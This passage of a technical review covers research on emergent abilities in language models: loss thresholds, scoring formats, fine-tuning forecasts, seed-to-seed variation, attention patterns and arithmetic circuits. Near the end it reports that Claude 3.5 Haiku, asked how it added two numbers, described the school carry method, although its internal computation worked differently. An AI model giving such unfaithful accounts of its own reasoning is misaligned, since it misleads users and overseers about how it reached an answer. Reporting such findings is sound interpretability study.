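| Exam questions | MMLU / C-Eval | −0.903 / −0.884 | −0.804 / −0.831 | near chance until about 2.2 |
| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K / GSM8K-Chinese | −0.874 / −0.829 | −0.975 / −0.948 | near chance until about 2.2 |

On the eight tests where scores rise from the start, a model's loss predicts its score regardless of the model's size. On the exams and word problems, all three large models stay at chance until their loss falls to about 2.2, and then their scores climb gradually. When the researchers plotted scores against training compute instead, the three models followed different curves on most tests, so loss predicts these scores better than compute does.

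The evidence for the threshold comes from the three large models. None of the 28 smaller ones was trained on more than 500 billion tokens, and all of them were still close to chance on the exams and word problems. Their results support the claim that loss predicts scores on the other eight tests, but don't show what happens below a loss of 2.2. Public models couldn't provide this evidence, because Meta had not released intermediate checkpoints of its LLaMA models and the largest Pythia model was at chance on MMLU and GSM8K. On question answering and common-sense reasoning, both families followed a single curve against loss, except that the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA lagged behind smaller models early in training. Du and colleagues suspected that smoothing in the published graphs caused this.

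The correlations suggest that, above the threshold, scores on the GSM8K word problems were rising slowly from near zero while MMLU scores were flat. When a score is flat, random variation scrambles the order of the checkpoints and weakens the Spearman correlation, as happened on MMLU and C-Eval. On the word problems, the same checkpoints fall in almost as regular an order as on the smooth tests.

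A loss of 2.2 is also where GPT-3's arithmetic began to improve, but the tokenisers and text were different, so this is probably a coincidence. Du and colleagues' 12 tests included no plain arithmetic, letter unscrambling or ANLI, so the experiment doesn't establish a threshold for any of the original GPT-3 outliers. The researchers did test three of the BIG-Bench tasks on which Wei and colleagues had reported sudden jumps, and found a turning point in each.

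They attribute the flat stretch to the difficulty of the tasks. RACE and MMLU are both sets of multiple-choice exam questions, given with solved examples in the prompt, but a RACE question comes with an article containing the answer, while MMLU draws on school, university and professional knowledge. This is plausible, but they had no separate measure of difficulty, and difficulty doesn't explain why exams and word problems start to improve at the same loss. They also compare the pattern to grokking, in which a small network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data.

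### From a loss to a model size

Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. For a task with loss threshold $\eta$, they write the normalised score as

$$\text{score}(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ increases as the loss $L$ falls. The formula permits a jump at $\eta$, but the measured curves climb gradually from there, so the threshold is a bend in the curve.

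They then turn the threshold into a model size. When models of different sizes train on the same amount of text, their loss follows

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $L_\infty$ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on that amount of text, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. A model beats chance when $L(N) < \eta$, which means $(N_0/N)^{\alpha} < \eta - L_\infty$. Solving for $N$ gives

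$$N > N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

The threshold size grows without limit as $L_\infty$ approaches $\eta$. If $L_\infty$ is above $\eta$, no model trained on that amount of text will beat chance, however large it is.

The researchers give no values for the constants. The Chinchilla formula that Finnveden used can supply some for illustration. $L_\infty$ is then the floor of 1.69 plus the formula's data term, and the size term takes the place of $(N_0/N)^{\alpha}$. With a threshold of 2.2, this gives:

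| Training tokens | Loss of an infinitely large model | Threshold size |
|---|---|---|
| 24 billion | 2.20 | no size is enough |
| 100 billion | 2.03 | 8.9 billion parameters |
| 300 billion | 1.94 | 2.5 billion parameters |
| 3 trillion | 1.82 | 0.8 billion parameters |

Models that differ in size by a factor of ten can thus reach the same loss threshold, so researchers who plot scores against size will disagree about where an ability begins. Du and colleagues mention one such case, in which the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text.

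The sizes in the table do not apply to the models in this experiment. The Chinchilla formula gives a loss of about 2.15, just past the threshold, for a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens, but the experiment's model with that size and token count was still near chance.

### Whether a continuous measure removes the bend

Accuracy on a multiple-choice question changes only when the model's favourite option changes. A model could therefore move probability towards the right answers for a long time without gaining a point. To test this objection, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had raised, Du and colleagues rescored their checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the average probability of the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which on a single question is

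$$\sum_{j} (p_j - y_j)^2$$

where $p_j$ is the model's probability for option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A model's score on a test is its average over all the questions, and lower is better.

The baseline Brier score is 0.75, the best average a model can get without reading the question. A model that ignores the question and gives the four options probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_4$ every time has an average score of $0.5 + \sum_j q_j^2$, because each letter is the right answer equally often in these tests. This average is lowest, at 0.75, when each letter gets 25%. A model that is always certain of A scores 1.5.

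The curves for the Brier score and the probability of the correct option both bend at about the same loss as the accuracy curve. The Brier score also fell at losses above the threshold, but it never went below 0.75 there. A model that at first favours one letter and gradually spreads its probability evenly will show this fall without learning anything about the questions. The probability of the correct option is easier to interpret, because a model that ignores the question averages 25% whichever letter it favours.

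Other researchers had seen smooth improvement on BIG-Bench, and Du and colleagues reply to two such findings in an appendix. Xia and colleagues (2023) found that models' ability to predict the text of the correct option improved smoothly on nearly every task. Du and colleagues point out that models also get better at predicting the wrong options, because they get better at predicting text in general. In Xia and colleagues' data, the predictions for correct and incorrect options diverged only at the end of training. This is a good reply because a multiple-choice test measures the difference between right and wrong options.

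The other reply concerns the four tasks on which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had made jumps disappear by using the Brier score. Some of the published scores looked too low for such small models, so Du and colleagues guessed that the scores had been divided by the number of options. Random guessing would then score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the task with four and 0.16 on the task with five, and only the largest model would beat it. This reply is less convincing because it depends on a guess about how someone else processed the data.

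Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found the bend with a log-probability measure, on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. They used the separately developed OpenLLaMA models, so the MMLU result doesn't depend on one research group's training set-up. Neither study rescored GSM8K this way. Its exact-match scoring may account for part of its flat stretch, which would fit the slow rise in its correlations.

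### Knowing the answer and naming its letter

MMLU prompts usually list the options as A, B, C and D, and the model answers with a letter. A small model might know that Canberra is the capital of Australia but be unable to connect "Canberra" with the letter next to it. Its probabilities for the four letters would then not reflect that knowledge, and every measure calculated from them, including the continuous ones, would stay at chance.

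Researchers can check for this by scoring the text of the answers instead of their letters. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes both methods. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists the options, and the model's answer is the most probable letter after "Answer:". In full-text scoring, also called cloze scoring, each option follows the question on its own, and the model's answer is the option with the highest log-probability, often averaged over its tokens. The prompt doesn't include the other options, so their order can't affect the result.

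*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) explains that full-text scoring has its own problems. An option can get a high probability because it is a common phrase, whether or not it answers the question. Corrections for this need extra computation or depend on the tokeniser, and the model cannot compare the options.

Even capable models can score close to chance because of the answer format. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families with no solved examples in the prompt. The table shows average accuracy on four of their eight tests.

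| Test | Chance | Letter | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 25% | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50% | 60.3% | 78.0% |

On HellaSwag, the same models have a normalised score of 0.13 when scored on the answer's letter and 0.61 when scored on its full text. So the format alone can keep a score near chance even when a model has most of the ability. Adding up to ten solved examples to the prompt narrowed the gaps between formats but often did not close them.

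MMLU shows the opposite pattern and favours letters, because many of its questions make little sense without the options. A model scored by full text can answer "Which of the following is a renewable energy source?" only by luck, since many answers would be natural continuations. A low full-text score on MMLU is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Lee and colleagues explain the MMLU result in the same way, and they think HellaSwag favours full text because language models are trained to continue passages.

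The evidence that answering by letter is what holds small models back is suggestive. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, accepts both formats because smaller models that have had only pre-training need the full text of the answers, while larger ones can use letters. According to *OPEN-1B* (2026), OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, scored 26.9% on lettered MMLU after 4 trillion tokens of training, but 67.5% on HellaSwag in the better of the two formats. Its developers reported MMLU by letter only because, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), letters work much better on that test for the models in their comparison. OLMo 2 1B was the smallest of those models, and its MMLU score, two points above guessing, doesn't show how it would have done with full text.

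Two groups ran into the problem while building models. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) tracked both formats on an Arabic version of MMLU while a 1.6-billion-parameter English model learned Arabic, and concludes that full-text scoring measures progress during pre-training more reliably. *Steerable by Design* (2026) reports that early versions of its 3-billion-parameter chat model answered multiple-choice questions with a paragraph containing the right answer, even when the prompt asked for a letter. The developers added training examples that state which letter belongs to which option and ask the model to repeat it. However, that model had trouble following the instruction, which is a different failure from giving the wrong letter.

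Research on the inner workings of models also suggests that naming the letter is a separate step from choosing the answer. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats multiple-choice answering as two computations, choosing an option and binding it to its symbol. It draws on Lieberum and colleagues (2023), who found attention heads that attend mainly from the last token of the prompt to the correct letter. These heads may encode an option's position in the list, which the model then converts into a letter. A model could plausibly learn to name the letter at a different stage of training from the facts it needs to answer the question.

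*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports two results that count against answer letters as the whole explanation. GSM8K, which asks for a number instead of a letter, starts to improve at the same loss as MMLU. RACE improves from the start, although its prompts have a format similar to MMLU's. If the models chose letters on RACE at losses above 2.2, they could already connect options with letters, at least when the answer was in the article. Scoring the same checkpoints on MMLU by the full text of the answers would be a more direct check, but the researchers did not do this.

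### Fine-tuning weaker checkpoints

If a small model has an ability that the test fails to bring out, a little fine-tuning (further training on solved examples of the task) should reveal it. Snell and colleagues tried this with intermediate checkpoints of the 3-, 7- and 13-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA models on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. They first confirmed that models of different sizes scored alike at equal loss, both with few-shot prompts and after fine-tuning.

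To locate the threshold, they fitted a flat line that turns into a slope:

$$\text{accuracy} = A \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

$B$ is the score at chance, $A$ is the steepness of the rise, and $E$ is the loss at which the rise begins. Fine-tuning moved $E$ to a higher loss, so weaker checkpoints began to beat chance, and more fine-tuning examples moved it further. But the flat stretch remained. After training on the 14,042 questions of the MMLU test set, the weakest checkpoints still scored near chance on the separate validation set.

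The letter explanation can account for only some of these results. Fourteen thousand questions with lettered answers are ample practice in matching options to letters, so the weakest checkpoints should have improved if they lacked only that skill, but they did not. The better checkpoints, which beat chance only after fine-tuning, might well have lacked only that skill. But fine-tuning also moved the threshold on GSM8K, which has no lettered answers.

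The researchers then tried smaller interventions on MMLU. Prompts with no solved examples gave the same threshold as prompts with five. Prefix tuning, which adds a few trained vectors in front of the prompt without changing the model's parameters, improved the models that were already above chance but didn't move the threshold. LoRA fine-tuning, which allows only low-rank changes to the model's weight matrices, moved the threshold about as far as full fine-tuning did, even at rank 1, the simplest version.

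So a small change to the parameters was enough, while better prompts were not. This is consistent with the checkpoints already having most of the ability, but also with fine-tuning speeding up a change that was about to happen anyway. Snell and colleagues leave open which is right.

They used the shift for forecasting. Training the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints on different numbers of examples $D$ gives a series of thresholds, which they fitted with

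$$E(D) = k\,(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C$$

To predict the few-shot threshold, they set $D$ to the number of solved examples in the prompt. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the thresholds they later observed in the larger models. They predicted the MMLU and GSM8K thresholds from models with about a quarter of the compute of the first model to beat chance. For CommonsenseQA and CoLA, they needed models with about half the compute of the first model to beat chance.

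An error of 0.1 nats in these forecasts can correspond to a large difference in model size. The researchers estimated that 0.15 nats separates a LLaMA 2 model with 70 billion parameters from one with about 325 billion. The method also depends on having the right fine-tuning data. When they left out the three smallest sets of examples, the error rose to about 1 nat on CommonsenseQA and 1.5 on CoLA. LLaMA 2 70B solved 0.16% of problems on APPS, a difficult programming test. The researchers forecast that models would rise above chance on it at around 325 billion parameters, but they had no way to check this.

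The experiments are also evidence against the idea that a task has one fixed loss threshold. The two versions of OpenLLaMA differ only in their training text. Snell and colleagues measured the loss of both on the same validation text, taken from the web collection C4. The second version rose above chance at a higher loss on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, which they took as a sign that its training data was better. Two models can therefore predict the same web text equally well while only one performs above chance on a task. Du and colleagues may have found a single threshold for models of all sizes because they trained every model on the same corpus.

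### Predictable for some tests, unpredictable for others

Researchers disagree about whether loss or compute predicts test scores in general. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, by Lourie, Hu and Cho, re-examines models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on several corpora and tested on 46 tasks. A task counted as predictable if its score closely followed a simple function of loss, such as

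$$\text{score} = a\,e^{cL} + b$$

Only 18 tasks did. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or rose late along an S-curve.

The choice of validation text also changed the results. On HellaSwag, models trained on two different corpora followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at equal loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching the validation text reversed which corpus appeared to produce better models.

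They then compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of a separate study on the ten tasks both had used. Scores on CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in the other, which used fewer answer options. MMLU scores improved with lower loss in both, but the shape and noise of the curves differed greatly. The two studies differed in architecture, prompts, number of solved examples and whether they scored letters or full text, so the answer format could explain part of the difference in results.

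*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, reports much better predictability. They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks, including GSM8K and HellaSwag. They predicted the normalised accuracy $Q$ directly from training compute $C$:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

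After fitting the constants $A$ and $\alpha$ on smaller training runs, they predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average. Predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss was less reliable, because the errors of the two steps compounded.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the two studies included. Krajewski and colleagues trained their main set of models on one mixture of text with one recipe, which removes most of the variation that Lourie and colleagues documented. They fitted their formula only to runs at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy, and they say forecasts become reliable only above an amount of compute that varies by task. When they trained on C4 alone, their models stayed at chance on code and mathematics. They did not test on MMLU. Their formula therefore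 works for models already above chance, but it does not predict when a model still at chance will start to improve.

Their formula raises a doubt about the threshold, though, because it has no threshold and still produces a long flat stretch. When $A/C^{\alpha}$ is 4, $Q$ is 1.8%, which on a four-way test means 26.4% accuracy. Accuracy is 35% when the ratio is 2 and 53% when it is 1. A graph of these scores would look flat and then bend upwards, although the curve is smooth everywhere. Snell and colleagues chose a fit with a built-in corner because the corner marks a definite starting point, and the formula with threshold $\eta$ sets the score to exactly zero whenever loss is above $\eta$.

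MMLU has 14,042 questions, which gives it a sampling error of about 0.4 points near chance, so it should be possible to tell 26.4% from 25%. Above a loss of 2.2, MMLU scores do not rise consistently as loss falls, which suggests that the curve is flat or very nearly flat there. GSM8K scores are more orderly and fit a smooth curve better, although the formula's average error on that test was 5.6 points, the largest of the 12 tests.

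## Ten copies of the same model that differ only in their random start

Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes get equal scores at equal loss, but they trained each of their three large models only once. If loss determined when an ability appears, a second run of the same model should acquire it at about the same point. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for when abilities appeared in 50 small language models, ten copies at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters.

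Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine new copies of each size of Pythia model to add to the original. They kept the text and the training settings the same and changed only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. The seed determines both the model's initial parameters and the order of the training text. Because the training program shuffles the documents before joining them into long sequences, no two copies are trained on quite the same sequences. The experiments can't separate the effect of the initial parameters from the effect of the shuffling.

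Each copy was trained on about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps. Each step adjusts the parameters once, after about 2.1 million tokens. The saved checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, except for some very early ones.

### A different step in each copy

Baherwani and colleagues used one prompt for each of four tasks.

| Task | What the prompt contains | Right next token |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | a string that ends in 9, then the same string without its last token | 9 |
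| Repetition in context | a word seen earlier in the prompt, now broken off after "atten" | "tion" |
| Pattern completion | a numbered list | the next number |
| Indirect object identification | a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary |

An ability counted as present once the right token was the model's most probable next token. On the copying prompt, all ten copies reached this point at 160 and at 410 million parameters, but some copies at the smaller sizes never did. The training step at which they reached it varied from copy to copy and came earlier on average in larger models.

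The probability of the right token stayed very small until that point and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. This probability is continuous, so a strict scoring rule did not create the jump. The jump may still be less sudden than it looks, because consecutive checkpoints are 2.1 billion training tokens apart, though that is under 1% of the run.

The researchers dated the jumps by training step, which corresponds roughly to loss. Copies of one size have read the same amount of text at each step, and van der Wal and colleagues found that training went much the same way in all of them, apart from two 410-million-parameter copies whose loss spiked. A copy that acquires an ability later therefore normally does so at a lower loss. The difference can be small, because loss falls slowly late in training. According to the data term of the Chinchilla formula, loss falls by only about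 0.06 nats between steps 50,000 and 100,000, and by about 0.4 between step 5,000 and the end. The loss threshold for these models is therefore a range, which may be fairly narrow even when the steps are widely spread.

The advantage of size may not continue in still larger models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed single training runs of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, testing them on 70 sentences of the John and Mary kind. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task fastest, and the two largest were no quicker than the 160-million-parameter one. Their measure was easier to satisfy, since a model only had to prefer Mary to John, not to every other token.

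### Attention patterns

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. For each token $i$, a head gives a weight $A_{ij}$ to every token $j$ up to and including $i$. The weights add up to 1. The head then outputs a weighted average of vectors $v_j$, which it computes from those tokens:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The grid of weights $A$ is the head's attention pattern. Early in training the weights are usually spread almost evenly, so the output is roughly an average over the whole prompt. In a trained head, the weights may fall almost entirely on one or two tokens.

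Copying a string takes two attention heads. Suppose the prompt contains "8 9" and later ends in "8". The first head always attends to the previous token, so the vector at the 9 records that an 8 came before it. The second head, at the final 8, gives most of its weight to a token that has an 8 before it, in this case the 9, and copies that token. Neither head is much use without the other, and both attention patterns appeared in the models that had learned the task.

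Before the jump, one head mistakenly gave a lot of weight to John when the model had to produce the final name in the John and Mary sentence. After the jump, most of that weight was on Mary.

### Moving patterns between checkpoints

To test whether new attention patterns cause the jump or merely accompany it, Baherwani and colleagues ran the last checkpoint before the jump and the first one after it on the same prompt. They replaced one head's pattern in the earlier checkpoint with the same head's pattern from the later one, leaving everything else unchanged, including the vectors $v_j$. They repeated this for each head and ranked the heads by how much the swap raised the probability of the right token. They left out heads that had only shifted weight towards the first token of the prompt, a change that is common in trained models and hard to interpret.

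Copying the attention patterns of the top 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the difference between the two. Copying fewer heads' patterns recovered less, so the ability did not depend on a single head. The earlier checkpoint could evidently already use the right tokens once it attended to them. This fits the finding by Snell and colleagues that a rank-1 change to the parameters is enough to move the threshold on MMLU.

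The measured effect is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt they then tested. The attention patterns also came from a model that had already solved that prompt. Swapping them in therefore gives the receiving model the positions to attend to, which is most of the answer on a copying task.

A single prompt is also weak evidence of an ability. The experiments used single prompts because performance on different prompts for the same task jumped at different training steps, which made the results harder to interpret. All ten of the 410-million-parameter copies solved the original copying prompt, but only seven solved every prompt in a follow-up check. In those seven, two prompts shared an average of about 6 of their top 16 attention heads, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance, though in one copy they shared only 2. The copies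 therefore seem to reuse some heads across prompts, but part of the randomness in the results may come from the particular prompt rather than the ability as a whole.

### The parity of 3 bits out of 16

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task where it is known. The input is 16 random bits and the output is another 16. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits, 0 if their sum is even and 1 if it is odd. The choice of three bits differs between output bits but stays fixed throughout training.

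Suppose the three relevant bits are 1, 0 and 1. Their sum is 2, so the output is 0. If a model reads only the first two, the correct output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, depending on the third bit.

| Relevant bits the model reads | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 100% |

There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16. A model that uses only the number of 1s among the 16 bits can reach at most about 52% accuracy, slightly better than chance. Training changes parameters in directions that lower the loss, but here almost no direction lowers it until a pattern is nearly right. The loss on each output bit therefore stays near ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and then falls.

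The total loss of a transformer with one layer and eight heads had long flat stretches with sharp drops between them, and each drop came when the model learned one output bit. For one bit, two heads went from nearly even attention weights to the right pattern between steps 2,500 and 3,000. Runs with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

The researchers then gave the model the right attention pattern by raising the scores of the relevant bits in every head before the head turned its scores into weights. The model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately, so computing the parity of the right bits is evidently easy once the model attends to them.

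Without this help, the model made no progress on some versions of the task in 10,000 steps. The table includes a second task, in which each output depends on three neighbouring cells in a row of coloured cells. The model has to work out from the earlier rows which of 256 rules applies.

| Task | Without help, after 10,000 steps | With the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, 8 input bits, any number relevant | learned | not needed |
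| Parity, 16 input bits, 3 relevant | learned | learned almost at once |
| Parity, 16 input bits, 8 relevant | almost no progress | learned in under 1,000 steps |
| Parity, 32 input bits | almost never learned, except with 1 or all 32 relevant | – |
| Neighbouring cells, 512 cells per row | no progress | flat stretch of about 100 steps |

The number of possible patterns can't be the whole explanation. There are 496 pairs among 32 bits, fewer than the 560 triples among 16, yet the only 32-bit cases the researchers name as learned are those with one relevant bit or all of them. In the task with coloured cells, the pattern is simple at every length, but longer rows still produce longer flat stretches. "Never learned" here means not learned within 10,000 steps, so longer training might change some of these results.

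More attention heads lowered the final loss on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for patterns on its own, so with more heads, one is more likely to find the right pattern. This would help explain why larger models acquire abilities earlier. Extra layers did not help on parity, where models with 8 or 12 layers failed completely. MLP-Mixer, a network that learns a fixed way of mixing positions and has no attention heads, learned parity about ten times faster than the transformer, so part of the difficulty comes from the way transformers search for patterns.

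### Why the flat stretch lasts so long

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied a task in which a partly right pattern helps a little. Each output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, modulo 17. The share of a small transformer's attention on the right positions rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. Much of this rise came while the loss was still almost flat, so a model can make progress even when its loss barely changes.

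They also changed the attention weights on the right positions during training. Multiplying these weights by 10 from the start shortened the flat stretch, and multiplying them by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. The flat stretch disappeared when they started a network with the attention parameters of a fully trained one, but not when they started it with the trained versions of the other parts. They saw similar flat stretches in other tasks, including the addition of numbers with up to four digits, but left open why attention is so slow to learn.

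Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, offer an answer for a simplified model that has to find one relevant token among $T$. Two quantities have to grow. One is $w$, which measures how well the model turns the relevant token into the right answer. The other is $a$, the lead of the relevant token's attention score over the others. Both start at zero, and near the start of training they follow

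$$\frac{dw}{dt} = k\,(1 + a), \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = k\,w, \qquad k = \frac{1}{T\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of values in each token's vector. Attention gets no signal until $w$ has grown, and $w$ grows slowly because the relevant token makes up only $1/T$ of what the model reads. The solution is $w = \sinh(kt)$ and $a = \cosh(kt) - 1$. At $kt = 0.1$, $w$ is about 0.1 but $a$ is only 0.005. After that each speeds up the other, and the loss falls quickly.

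The length of the flat stretch is then roughly proportional to $T\sqrt{d}$, so doubling the sequence length doubles the flat stretch. Simulations of the simplified model agreed closely. In a standard two-layer transformer on a more realistic version of the task, doubling the sequence length made the flat stretch about 1.7 times as long, and repeating the relevant token within the sequence shortened it. The equations assume the model has only one pattern to find, so they explain the delay before a jump better than why ten copies of a language model jump at different steps.

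### Two peaks at one size

Ten copies are too few to show how scores are distributed at a given model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit sums. The models wrote the digits of their answers in reverse order and had extra markers to help them line up the digits. At many sizes the accuracies formed two peaks, one for runs that mostly succeeded and one for runs that mostly failed.

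As the models grew, the most common accuracy jumped, but the share of runs that got more than 20% of sums right rose gradually. For example, if this share were 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four sizes, and successful runs scored 90% and failed runs 0%, the average score would rise smoothly from 9% to 27%, 54% and 81%. A researcher who trained one model per size would see only scores of 0% and 90%, with a jump at a size that depended on luck. In the actual experiments, accuracy rose almost in a straight line across sizes for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others. No run succeeded in the smallest models, so there was also a real minimum size.

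The researchers repeated the test with Qwen2.5, a family of public language models. Training many models from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a 500-million-parameter model to random values, then continued training it on a mix of news text and practice questions for MMLU. They did this 80 times for each proportion of practice questions. With 5% practice questions, most runs scored close to 0%. With 10%, one group of runs stayed close to 0% and another scored 25% or more. With more than 20%, every run scored around chance or better. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 10% was enough for every run to reach that level.

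The failed runs scored 0% on a four-way test, much worse than guessing, because they did not produce a valid answer letter at all. The two groups therefore differ mainly in whether they had relearned the answer format. The two peaks remained when the researchers measured the loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy, but the loss on the training text had a single smooth peak across the 80 runs. This is the most direct evidence that runs with similar language-model loss can differ sharply in one ability. The evidence would be stronger if each run's training loss were shown with its MMLU score, because the successful runs might all be at the lower end of that single peak. Replacing two layers of a finished model is also a rough stand-in for training one from scratch.

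Larger models can still learn the wrong rule. In a third experiment, the models turned statements into questions. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Runs with three layers scored around 70%. Most runs with six layers scored 100%, but a few learned the wrong rule, applied it consistently and scored 0%.

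### Whole tests and single abilities

These results are compatible with Du and colleagues' finding, because a test score averages over many questions. If each copy learns to answer different questions at different times, the copies can still have the same average at the same loss. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia copies of the same size had similar average accuracy on most tests but agreed only moderately on individual questions, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports similarly stable averages in a larger model, with average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model.

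The averaging fails when every question in a test depends on the same skill. The answer format was such a skill in the Qwen experiment, and the whole test score jumped when the model learned it. Long addition may be similar, since every sum needs the same handling of carries, and 40-digit sums behaved that way in small transformers. But those models were trained only on sums. Baherwani and colleagues tested neither arithmetic nor ANLI in language models, and their largest model has 410 million parameters, about a thirtieth of the size at which GPT-3's two-digit addition improved sharply. OpenAI published one run for each GPT-3 size, so it is unknown whether a second 13-billion-parameter model would also have scored 55.5% on two-digit addition, or closer to 12% or 100%.

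## What models that can add have learned to compute

Finnveden supposed that arithmetic scores stay flat until a model learns the method, and then rise quickly. If he was right, a model that can add should contain a recognisable procedure for adding, and copies saved early in training should lack it. Researchers have looked for this procedure inside several language models, and a few have followed its development during training.

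### The parts that do the adding

In a transformer, layers of attention heads alternate with layers of neurons, which work on each token separately. A neuron becomes active when the token's internal values match a certain pattern, and then adds a fixed vector to those values. After the last layer, the model turns the values into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

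A circuit is a minimal set of these parts that carries out one task. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as the last digit of a sum, from the model's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether the answer changes.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, searched for the arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, all public models. They used bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number was a single token, and kept only those the model got right. To test one part of the model, they replaced that part's output with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities moved towards the other problem's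 answer.

In the smaller Llama model, six attention heads were enough for addition. Three of them copied the first number, the operator and the second number to the last position in the prompt, where neurons computed the answer. A probe could read the answer accurately only at that position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit of heads and neurons with average values, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance across the four operations. It needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, in the second half of the model.

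### A rough size and a last digit

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the model's neuron layers with a substitute trained to imitate them. The substitute's units, called features, are easier to interpret than neurons, and researchers can trace which features influence which others.

They found two paths running in parallel:

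- On the rough path, one feature responds to adding something near 57. It feeds a feature for a number near 36 plus a number near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92.
- On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that pair of last digits, which feeds a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The rough path estimates the whole sum at about 92. The exact path finds the last digit, 5, and works like the table of one-digit sums that children memorise. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The carried 1 doesn't appear as a separate step, because the rough path estimates the whole sum at once. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the school method, including the carry. The researchers attribute this to the training text, from which the model learns how people explain sums.

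The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text with no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960, it helps predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A model can therefore improve its predictions of ordinary text by learning to add.

The features belong to a substitute that only approximates the real model, so they could be by-products of the method. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports similar units among the actual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, tested on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some neurons respond to the last digit of the sum and others to its tens digit, as in Claude, and one kind responds to whether the sum is odd or even.

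### Numbers on circles

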